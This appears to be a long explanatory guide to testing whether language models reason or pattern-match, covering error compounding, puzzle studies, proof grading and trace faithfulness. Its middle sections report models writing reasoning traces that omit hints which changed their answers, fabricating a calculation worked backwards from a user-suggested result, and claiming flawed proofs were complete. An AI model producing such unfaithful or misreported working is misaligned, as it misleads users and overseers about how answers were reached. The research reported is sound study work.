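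A few short problems can't predict performance on long ones. A model that answers 100 one-step questions correctly may still have a true success rate of only 96.4%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. At that rate, its chance of getting all the steps right in a 100-step problem would be 2.5%.

### Multiplication in 2023

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an early case that longer problems expose pattern-matching. When they asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, it was right 59% of the time. With longer numbers, its accuracy fell towards zero.

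They drew each calculation as a computation graph, a diagram with a point for every intermediate result and arrows to it from the numbers it depends on. In 7 × 49, for example, 7 × 9 = 63 gives the last digit, 3, and a 6 to carry. Then 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the 6 makes 34, so the answer is 343. The graph shows how many steps in a row depend on one another, and which parts of a calculation also occur in other problems.

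The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes as those in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples spelled out every step. The partial calculations in the problems it got right were more common in the training data than those in the problems it got wrong. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of the graph to pieces in their training data and had not learned a general method.

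The failure on larger problems is good evidence of pattern-matching in GPT-3, because compounding errors are unlikely to take a model from near-perfect accuracy to complete failure when the numbers grow by only a digit or two. The link with common partial calculations is weaker evidence, since those calculations may also have been the easy ones. The paper also proves that errors compound exponentially under certain assumptions. This weakens the case for pattern-matching in GPT-4, because its accuracy would fall as problems got longer whether or not it had a general method.

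### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which shares several authors with GSM-Symbolic, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In another, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

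The thinking models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and an attempt failed if any move was illegal.

On small puzzles, models without thinking matched or beat the thinking versions. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's score fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. The models wrote longer reasoning traces as the puzzles grew. Near the point of collapse, the traces got shorter, even though most were well within the token limit. Giving the models an algorithm to follow did not help.

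The number of moves didn't predict which puzzles were hard. Claude nearly always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them.

Compounding can explain part of the collapse. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 50. If half the attempts have gone wrong by then, the accuracy per move is about 98.6%, and the chance of completing all 255 moves is

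0.986²⁵⁵ ≈ 3%.

So a steady error rate of 1.4% per move would produce the collapse at eight disks. But at that rate Claude would have solved only about 65% of five-disk towers, and it solved nearly all of them. So the models must have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzles, which simple compounding does not predict.

### Which objections hold

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections was that long solutions would not fit in the 64,000 tokens available. A move takes about ten tokens, so the 8,191 moves for 13 disks would exceed that limit. This is correct, and the Apple group has since dropped towers of more than 12 disks. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit.

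The reply suggests that models cut their answers short by choice, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A tester should count such an answer separately from a wrong one. Shortened answers can't explain most of the failures Apple reported, though, because the first wrong move usually came early in the list.

The objection to the river-crossing puzzles is decisive for the larger sizes. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study scored every attempt at these sizes as a failure. The revised version leaves out these sizes and notes that most models were already failing at three pairs.

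Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though the number of trials was small. This shows they could produce the procedure, but the program is a standard programming exercise, so approximate retrieval would be enough to write it. Asking for a program also changes the test, because the computer carries out all 32,767 moves. The Apple group had barred tools for this reason.

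The group also responded to a suggestion that random sampling caused the collapse. At temperature 0, DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% with ordinary sampling. This rules out sampling as the main cause, but errors could still compound across steps, since a model can make mistakes without randomness.

### What later tests found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more, so the length of a single answer was not the main problem. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports this with a test in which no answer reached the token limit.

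In the river-crossing puzzle, Gemini solved versions with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but struggled with five pairs when it held three. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so a solver only has to repeat a simple pattern. With three seats and five pairs, very few sequences of crossings work. A longer solution is therefore not always harder to find, so a test of how length affects performance should keep the difficulty of each step the same.

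Models of that period did fail on the larger towers. Whether they failed at reasoning depends on the difference between planning (deciding what steps to take) and execution (carrying them out). In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) removed most of the planning from the Tower of Hanoi by giving the models a rule for which disk to move. The rule is to write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, with its last 1 in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Raju and Netrapalli also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be wrong.

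Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. Raju and Netrapalli argue that small errors in the model's attention build up until one of them changes a token. In their tests of three thinking models, pⁿ fitted the results badly because accuracy stayed near 100% on short tasks before falling. A curve with two adjustable numbers fitted nearly all their results, on tasks that included multiplication and reversing lists.

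The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro's addition of long numbers, where accuracy varied erratically with length. The researchers suspected that Gemini was using different methods for different lengths, and when they told it to use one method, the curve fitted again. An erratic pattern is therefore a useful warning that a model may be switching methods. A smooth pattern is less informative, because a model that gradually runs out of familiar cases might also do well at first and then decline.

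Sinha and colleagues isolated execution with an even simpler task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one after another and asked for the running total. Without thinking or written working, most models were almost perfect on the first word, but accuracy for even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation, models did worse on later steps, even though each step was scored only on whether it correctly updated the previous total. Earlier mistakes therefore made new ones more likely, an effect that pⁿ leaves out. Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not show this effect.

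They also measured how many numbers a thinking model could add in one reply while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result implies an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. Addition is easier than the Tower of Hanoi because the order of the steps doesn't matter, but the result shows that at least one model of 2025 could apply a simple procedure thousands of times.

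### Longer problems in 2026

In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, Liu and Ran (2026) varied the number of operations in a word problem separately from the size of its numbers. They tested two models with thinking mode off. The models either wrote out their working or wrote a Lean program for a computer to run. The table shows how accuracy changed as problems went from two operations to six, with 100 problems of each kind.

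| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit numbers, written working | 99% to 97% | 99% to 87% |
| Six-digit numbers, written working | 95% to 76% | 73% to 21% |
| Six-digit numbers, program | 100% to 94% | 100% to 92% |

Qwen wrote a correct program for 92% of the six-step problems with large numbers, so its main difficulty with them was the arithmetic. A screenshot of it failing one would still look like evidence that it can't connect six steps. Asking for a program is a fairer test of reasoning here than in the Tower of Hanoi, because each new word problem needs a different program.

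In *CodeWalk*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) joined existing programming problems into larger ones and compared some of the results with pⁿ. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates. The model could use tools when repairing bugs and completing proofs, but not in the other two tasks.

| | One problem | Two | Three | Ten | pⁿ for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair bugs | 100% | 86.5% | 78.6% | not tested | 100% |
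| Complete proofs about programs | 94% | 69% | 35% | 0% | 83% |
| Judge how running time grows | 68.8% | 65% | 57.5% | 35% | 33% |
| Judge whether two programs are equivalent | 98.8% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 72.3% | 96% |

GPT-5.6 Sol repaired every bug when given it alone but failed about a fifth of the tasks with three bugs, so independent errors can't explain the drop. Combining the bugs created new work. They shared files, so repairing one could disturb another, and the proofs had to fit together. The prompt also didn't include the number of bugs. The failed attempts at tasks with two and three bugs had used all ten rounds of corrections, so more rounds might have helped.

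On running time, the model did better than pⁿ predicts. It had to choose one of only seven labels for the whole program, so a mistake about one part did not always change the answer. On equivalence, GPT-5.6 Sol and the other strong model, Kimi-K3, increasingly answered "not equivalent" as the programs got longer. With ten problems joined, they recognised only about half of the equivalent pairs, which the overall score of 72% does not show.

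Newer models also lose accuracy on long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests them on writing code for three-dimensional scenes that unfold in stages. In one task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex.

*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tested models on simulated scientific research. A strong model solved most single questions but only 8 of 14 eight-stage investigations, while a reference solver solved 13. A model that got each stage right 93% of the time would be expected to solve about 8 of 14, so errors compounding across stages could explain the result. GPT-6.1 Sol still solved at least seven of every eight single questions when hidden complications were added, but investigations with 12 to 20 stages remained difficult.

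### Two, four, eight and sixteen stops

Anyone can run a small version of this test with the bus. A rule at each stop makes every step depend on the one before:

*A bus leaves the depot with 26 passengers. At stop 1, if more than 30 people are on board, 9 get off; otherwise 8 get on. At stop 2, if more than 30 people are on board, 12 get off; otherwise 5 get on. How many are on board after stop 2?*

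There are 34 people on board after the first stop and 22 after the second. If the bus starts with 19 to 42 passengers and the numbers getting on or off are all between 4 and 12, the total will stay between 19 and 42 however long the route is, so the arithmetic gets no harder. A spreadsheet can draw the numbers at random and calculate the answers with an IF formula.

Write ten new problems each with two, four, eight and sixteen stops. Ask each one in a new conversation, with memory and tools off, and record separately any answer that the chatbot cuts short. Then compare the results with what a steady error rate would produce:

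| Accuracy per stop | 2 stops | 4 stops | 8 stops | 16 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 19% |

Doubling the number of stops squares the expected success rate. A chatbot that gets 80% of the eight-stop problems right should get about 64% of the sixteen-stop ones right. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because a mistake can cancel out at a later stop.

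If the chatbot gets eight out of ten problems right at eight stops and none at sixteen, slips are an unlikely explanation, but ten problems at each length are too few to be sure. Its true success rate at eight stops could be as low as 44%. If slips were the only cause of failure, its success rate at sixteen would then be about 20%, and it would fail all ten problems about 11% of the time. Another 20 problems at each length would make the result much clearer.

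A current chatbot in thinking mode may well get all 40 right. Ten out of ten at sixteen stops puts its success rate on such routes at 69% or more, which corresponds to at least 97.7% per stop. Ten out of ten on one-stop problems would only put the per-stop rate at 69% or more. You can find the chatbot's limit by doubling the number of stops until it starts to make mistakes, which may take hundreds of stops.

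If accuracy drops sharply, a tester can find the first stop where the chatbot went wrong, tell it how many people were on board just before, and ask about that stop alone. If the chatbot usually gets such questions right, it can apply the rule but can't do so reliably over a long route. If it gets them wrong, the length of the route was not the main problem.

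## Checking the written working and the computation behind it

A tester has to read a chatbot's written working to find the step where it first went wrong. The working is worth reading even when the answer is right, because a bad method can produce a right answer. But even faultless working may not show how the model got its answer. A tester can check whether the answer depends on the written steps, and researchers with access to a model's internals can look for steps there.

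### A right total from wrong equations

Take this problem:

*Two adults and three children visit a zoo. An adult ticket costs $15 and a child's ticket costs $10. The family has a voucher for $10 off the total. How much do they pay?*

The answer is 2 × 15 + 3 × 10 − 10 = 50 dollars. Suppose a chatbot writes:

2 + 3 = 5 people

5 × 10 = 50 dollars

The total is right only because two mistakes cancel. Charging the adults the child's price makes the total $10 too low, and forgetting the voucher makes it $10 too high. If the voucher were worth $5, the right answer would be $55, but this method would still give $50.

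Another chatbot might write that the voucher pays for one child, so the family buys two adult tickets and two child's tickets, and 30 + 20 = 50. Few textbooks would use this method, but every step follows from the facts, so the working deserves full marks. Graders should check whether the steps are valid, even when they differ from the expected solution.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) includes a three-point scale for grading school word problems. A solution gets 3 if its logic is sound and its calculations are accurate. It gets 2 if its logic is sound but a slip in the last calculation makes the answer wrong. One example reaches the right answer but gets only 1, lower than a solution with that slip, because its steps are in an illogical order.

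A reader can grade a chatbot's working by finding the first step that doesn't follow from the question or from earlier steps, and noting whether the mistake is in the method or the arithmetic. The reader can then check that the final answer matches the last step, since chatbots sometimes work out one answer and report another.

### Olympiad proofs in 2025 and 2026

Written working matters most in proofs, where there may be no final number to check. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) graded 11 models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks school students for full proofs. Each model tried each problem four times. Two experts marked every solution out of seven, using a scheme they had prepared in advance.

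When graded on their written working for USAMO problems, the best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. By then, leading models were matching top human competitors on AIME, where only the final number counts. This contrast suggested that the models could find answers without being able to justify them. But USAMO problems are also much harder than AIME problems, so the low scores can't be attributed to the grading of the working alone.

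The errors are better evidence. The most common first mistake was a flaw in the logic, and some models dismissed a crucial step as trivial without proving it. The models claimed to have solved the problem in nearly every attempt. In one case, the model QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers met the conditions, but gave its final answer as just 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards models for producing a single final answer.

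Those scores are out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 USAMO and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%. Later that year, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their models had earned full marks on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The 2025 results apply to older models, so they don't show that current language models can't write valid proofs.

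A model that writes good proofs of true statements may also write bad proofs of false ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* altered results from recent mathematics papers to make them false, for example by reversing an implication, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it pointed out that the statement was false or admitted that it had no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. Asking for a proof implies that one exists, so some of these failures may reflect a tendency to comply with requests. Even so, GPT-5.4's near-perfect olympiad score would not have led a reader to expect its failures here.

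### How far to trust the graders

Grading proofs is slow, so researchers often have another language model do it. In 2025, a model's grades could be far too high. Human graders gave o3-mini's USAMO proofs an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5.

Newer models grade proofs better, but their accuracy varies. On the 2026 USAMO, Claude Opus 4.6's proofs earned 47.0% after human review. As a grader, GPT-5.4 also gave them 47.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. GPT-5.4's agreement with the human reviewers may be overstated, because they started from grades assigned by a jury of models that included GPT-5.4.

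Human graders also disagree. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct USAMO proofs to make 48 flawed ones. Two human graders gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human marks as closely as the two graders agreed with each other.

Scientific American reported that graders in the June round of First Proof, the test built on unpublished mathematics, accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to patch, and that some solutions were borderline. Those borderline cases may explain why *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives the top score as six out of ten, while the organisers' paper gives seven. For a smaller test, two people should grade the working separately, without knowing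 which model wrote it, and report the cases they disagree about.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A model's written working can also be valid and still show that it solved the problem in a way the test's designers did not intend. ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to state the rule as well as produce the grid, and compared them with people from an earlier study.

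In one puzzle the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the values that occur least often, sorting them, and taking the second smallest. The models received each colour as an arbitrary number from 0 to 9, and with the numbers in this puzzle, Claude's rule happened to fit every example and give the right output. It would probably fail if someone renumbered the colours.

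Mitchell, a member of the team, reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that, overall, when the grid was right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90%. In the team's paper, unintended or incorrect rules accompanied about 27% of correct grids for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

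The human figure is less certain than it looks, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. Leaving those out, people stated the intended rule 91% of the time (74 of every 81 cases). If all the unclassified rules were unintended, the figure would be 74%, close to the models' result. The true figure is probably well above that, but the gap between people and models could be smaller than 20 points. People also saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and nobody has tested whether people given numbers would use similar rules.

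Grading only the answers would also have underestimated the models' ability. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it produced the right grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. It often stated the right rule but failed to apply it. These are 2025 models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

Beger and colleagues found that, in over 90% of the cases they examined, the model's grid followed its stated rule. This makes the rules useful evidence, but the model could have found the grid some other way and then written a rule to fit.

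### Whether the answer depends on the steps

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes to an answer. In one, the question shapes the trace and the trace determines the answer. In the other, the model gets the answer directly from the question, without using the trace. Both routes can produce the same text, so a model that had memorized "$50" could still write out perfect working for the zoo problem.

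One test is to cut the written working short and make the model answer at once. If it gives the same answer after two steps as after ten, it didn't need the other eight. Another is to change an intermediate result and let the model continue. The answer should change too if it depends on that result. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues that ran both tests on Claude models and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task.

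Some of that variation is expected, because models can solve easy problems without writing out any steps. The tests are more informative on problems the model gets wrong when it has to answer immediately.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps. They stopped a small Qwen3 model after each step of its trace, had it finish the problem 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in that share when the step is added:

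importance = share with the step − share without it.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the set-up and should check again, but this had no effect. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the share of continuations reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. The two remarks look similar. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone, and those models did better than a simple baseline but missed much of what the measurements showed. So a chatbot that writes "let me check that" has not necessarily done a check that affects its answer.

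Nearly every trace on harder problem sets, such as AIME, had at least one important step, but fewer traces on easier sets did. Du and colleagues also found that with thinking mode on, the smallest model was likely to reach the right answer from the first step in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with it off. They conclude that thinking mode helps mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

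A high share at the first step shows that the model reliably solves the problem. It doesn't show that the model could do so without writing anything, because each continuation still writes out the rest of the reasoning. For the same reason, a step can score zero because the model would have written an equivalent one anyway. Unlike resampling, cutting the trace off and forcing an answer tests whether the writing is needed.

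### Influences that the trace leaves out

A trace can also leave out something that affected the answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggestion that a particular option is right. If a model chooses B without a hint and C with a hint that points to C, the hint probably changed its answer. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is complete.

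Young repeated the test in 2026 with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted that share better than its size did.

In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Someone who reads only the explanation in the chatbot's reply will miss most of these influences. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

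Hint tests show that a trace can be incomplete, but they are weaker evidence of whether a model can reason through a problem, because the hint supplies an answer and the model doesn't need to work one out. Du and colleagues cite other research suggesting that traces are more faithful when the model needs them to get the answer, as it would on a long calculation.

### An equation solver that ignored its own steps

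Nadgir and colleagues, who place pattern-matching and step-by-step reasoning on one spectrum, tested this dependence directly. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve equations such as

−4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122.

The solution is to subtract 10 from both sides, divide by −4, subtract 13 and divide by 2. The right-hand side goes from −122 to −132, 33, 20 and then 10, so *x* = 10. One copy learned to write the current equation after every operation. Another learned to list the operations without writing the equation, and a third gave the answer with no working.

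The copy that kept writing the equation was right 97.3% of the time, compared with 58.7% for the copy that only listed operations and 56.4% for the copy that showed no working. The listed operations looked like a solution but raised accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points.

The researchers then interfered with the working. At random points they replaced the model's next operation with a different one, such as "add 5 to both sides", and let it carry on. This doesn't change the value of *x*, but a solver that relies on its steps has to notice the extra 5 and remove it. Suppose it comes after the first step and the solver continues with the usual operations. The right-hand side then goes

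−132 → −127 → 31.75 → 18.75 → 9.375,

and the left-hand side is no longer just *x*. If the model still answers 10, it can't have got 10 by following those steps.

| | Wrote the equation after every step | Never wrote the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that had wrong steps, without interference | none | 16.6% |
| Right answers that had wrong steps, with interference | at most 3% | up to 35% |
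| Right answers when 30% of operations were replaced | 190 | 428 |
| Share of those answers whose working had been disturbed | 34.2% | 79.4% |

The copy that never wrote the equation therefore solved about 340 problems when its working was disturbed, while the other copy solved about 65. If changing the steps doesn't change the answer, the steps probably didn't produce it, even though this would look like a strength in a demonstration. The original equation was still in the prompt, and the model seems to have matched the answer to that.

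The other copy's mistakes are evidence that it used its working. When Nadgir and colleagues inserted an equation from a different problem, it tended to drop the original problem and solve the new equation correctly.

A robust model might instead be correcting the inserted error silently. The researchers tested whether the model skipped the inserted operation or internally replaced it with the right one, and neither explained the results. Recovery from an inserted error counts against the written steps only when it is unexplained. A larger chatbot might well notice the error and say so, which would be good evidence of reasoning because it requires comparing the step with the problem.

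These were small models trained on artificial working, but larger ones also seem to use what they have just written. Nadgir and colleagues let Qwen3-14B use only the question and the 70 most recent tokens of its trace. On GSM8K word problems, it kept about 75% of its normal accuracy. With 70 tokens picked at random from the trace instead, it solved none of the problems. That result is harder to interpret, because random fragments may also have stopped the model from writing coherently.

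### Texas, between Dallas and Austin

A model can also take steps that it never writes down. Anthropic researchers looked for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a more readable copy of parts of the network out of features, which are units of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept.

Researchers asked a model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it immediately answered "Austin". It could have done this by association, since Dallas and Austin often appear together in text. But the researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely.

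To check that the Texas features mattered, the researchers replaced them with features for California, and the model then answered "Sacramento". This is the internal equivalent of editing a written step to see whether the answer changes to match. The result is strong evidence of two-step reasoning in this case. The researchers also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so association also contributed to the answer "Austin".

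The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. These examples show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can take an intermediate step without writing it down, but not how often it does so or how many such steps it can chain together.

### How models add, and how they describe it

The same study examined how Claude adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total, while another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

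The method the model described is a correct way to add, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while it learned to add by getting better at predicting sums. A chatbot's account of how it solved a problem is therefore weak evidence of how it did so. However, the model gave this account after its answer, so the result doesn't show that working written before an answer is equally unreliable.

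In another example, the working was false when the model wrote it. The researchers asked Claude for a calculation involving a cosine that it could not work out, and mentioned that they had got 4. Claude wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, using a value for the cosine that led to 4. The researchers could see inside the network that it had worked backwards from 4 to find that value.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that several openly available models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules. One neuron might respond when the result should fall between 150 and 180, making every number in that range more likely. Enough of these rules together usually produce the answer, though no single rule does. The researchers conclude that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor simply recall memorised sums.

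If two pathways in a model combine to give the right total for sums it has never seen, they pass the test of generality and are doing more than recall. A patchwork of rules may also work well for small numbers and fail for large ones, which would fit the drop in accuracy when the numbers in a word problem get longer. Examining the model's computation can explain such a failure, but we still need tests with new problems to find where it begins.

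### Finding a signal is not finding a step

Some studies use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers reported that a single direction in this activity separates reasoning from memorisation. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. One direction separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy.

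A classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 96%, so the probe may have detected little more than the difference between mathematical and factual vocabulary. In a first version of the comparison, question length alone was enough to reach about 96.5%, and Nabi had to match the lengths to remove that clue.

The labels also described the type of question, not how the model answered it. A model can recall the answer to a mathematics problem or reason its way to a fact. A probe can show that the network contains some information, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, such as replacing Texas with California.

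### What outsiders can test

People who use a chatbot through an app can't swap its features, and they may see only a summary of its trace. They can still test whether it builds on written steps. For example, they could use the two-stop bus problem, in which the bus leaves the depot with 26 people and the correct totals are 34 after the first stop and 22 after the second.

You can start a new conversation, paste in the question with a first line of working that wrongly gives 28 people after the first stop, and ask the chatbot to continue. At the second stop, 12 people get off if more than 30 are on board, and otherwise 5 get on, so 28 would become 33.

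| Reply | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 33 | It continued from the number in the working |
| 22, with a note that the first total should be 34 | It checked the working against the question |
| 22, with no comment | It didn't use the working it was given |

The first two replies are compatible with reasoning. The third is ambiguous if thinking mode is on, because the chatbot may have redone the problem in a trace the user hasn't seen. It is best to turn thinking mode off or read the trace. It is also best to repeat the test at least ten times and include some conversations where the first line is correct. If the chatbot can't reach 22 from a correct first line, its replies to the wrong one are weak evidence of whether it reasons.

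A tester can also check whether hints influence the answer by asking the same question with and without "I think the answer is 24". If 24 appears more often with the hint, the tester can then check whether the working mentions the hint or presents 24 as the result of a calculation.

Programmers can also test whether the steps are necessary and sufficient, using only an API. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes this test and calls working that doesn't affect the answer "decorative". With an openly available model, anyone with a suitable computer can cut or edit the trace and examine the network, but the results can't be transferred to a commercial chatbot. Where the trace is hidden and nobody can edit it, the better evidence is still how the answers change when the facts of the problem change.

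## A worked example from screenshot to conclusion

Suppose someone posts a screenshot in which a chatbot, with thinking mode off, answers this question:

*Nora is 24 years older than her son Ben. In 6 years she will be three times as old as he will be then. How old is Ben now?*

The chatbot writes *n* and *b* for their present ages and sets up two equations:

n = b + 24

n + 6 = 3(b + 6)

The chatbot substitutes the first equation into the second, gets b + 30 = 3b + 18, and correctly answers 6. The caption reads, "This isn't pattern-matching. It worked out the algebra." The screenshot and all the results below are invented, but one person could run the test in a day, with two others to check the problems.

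### A claim that could fail

As it stands, the caption is hard to refute, because its author can put any wrong answer down to a slip. A better version says what should happen when a fact changes. Take this twin of the problem:

*Nora is 24 years older than her son Ben. In 6 years she will be three times as old as he is now. How old is Ben now?*

The second equation becomes n + 6 = 3b, so b + 30 = 3b and Ben is 15. The testable claim is that this version of the chatbot, with thinking mode off, does about as well on such twins as on ordinary age problems.

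The tester decides in advance what would count against the claim. The claim fails if the pairs where the chatbot solves only the original significantly outnumber the pairs where it solves only the twin, at the usual 5% level. Because a small test can miss a real gap, a claim that doesn't fail counts as supported only if the chatbot solves at least 34 of the 40 twins. The chatbot must also solve at least 32 of the 40 originals, since a chatbot that failed every problem would show no gap either.

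### Predictions before results

The tester then writes down what each rival explanation predicts:

- If the chatbot uses the facts, it will solve about as many twins as originals.
- If it applies a familiar recipe, it will solve far fewer twins, and its wrong answers will mostly be the originals' answers, such as 6 for Ben.
- If it sets up the equations correctly but slips in the arithmetic, it will make mistakes in both versions, with answers such as 14 or 16 under correct equations.
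- If the twins are unclear, people will get them wrong too.
- If the chatbot needs more room to work, thinking mode will shrink the gap.

An example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* shows why the list is useful. In 2007 psychologists reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top, but only in the helping scenes. When it bounced in both kinds of scene, the babies chose the two puppets equally often. The first team's lead author disputed the new experiments, but in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

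Preregistration means writing down the plan before collecting data, in a form that others can check. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom a tester has without it. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether an irrelevant number sways a model's estimates, varying the model, the prompt and other choices. Depending on the version, the models showed a strong human-like bias, no bias, or a bias in the opposite direction.

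Some economists object that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because a tester can quietly try many versions and report the one that worked. The plan should therefore mention any pilot runs. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a preregistered study that cost less than $5 in computing and whose registration disclosed that the researchers had already seen some of the results. For a test of this size, a dated file sent to a few other people is enough preregistration.

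### Forty problems and their twins

The tester uses eight kinds of change and writes five pairs for each, because forty copies of Nora and Ben with new numbers would be too much like one problem. In a pair of another kind, a father is 40 and his daughters are 9 and 13. The original asks in how many years his age will equal the sum of theirs (answer: 18). The twin asks in how many years the sum of their ages will equal his age today (answer: 9).

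The usual rules for fair variation apply, and the most important is that the twin's arithmetic should be no harder than the original's. For problems like Nora's that use "three times", a spreadsheet can calculate both answers. If the age difference is *d* and the number of years is *k*, Ben's age is d/2 − k in the original and (d + k)/2 in the twin. Both are positive whole numbers if *d* and *k* are even and *d* is more than twice *k*.

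Two people who haven't seen the answers then solve all 80 problems. To keep one version from giving away the other, each person can first solve half the originals and the twins of the other half, then take a break before solving the rest. The plan should state that a pair is dropped if either person's answer to either version differs from the key, unless, on rereading the problem, they agree it was a careless mistake.

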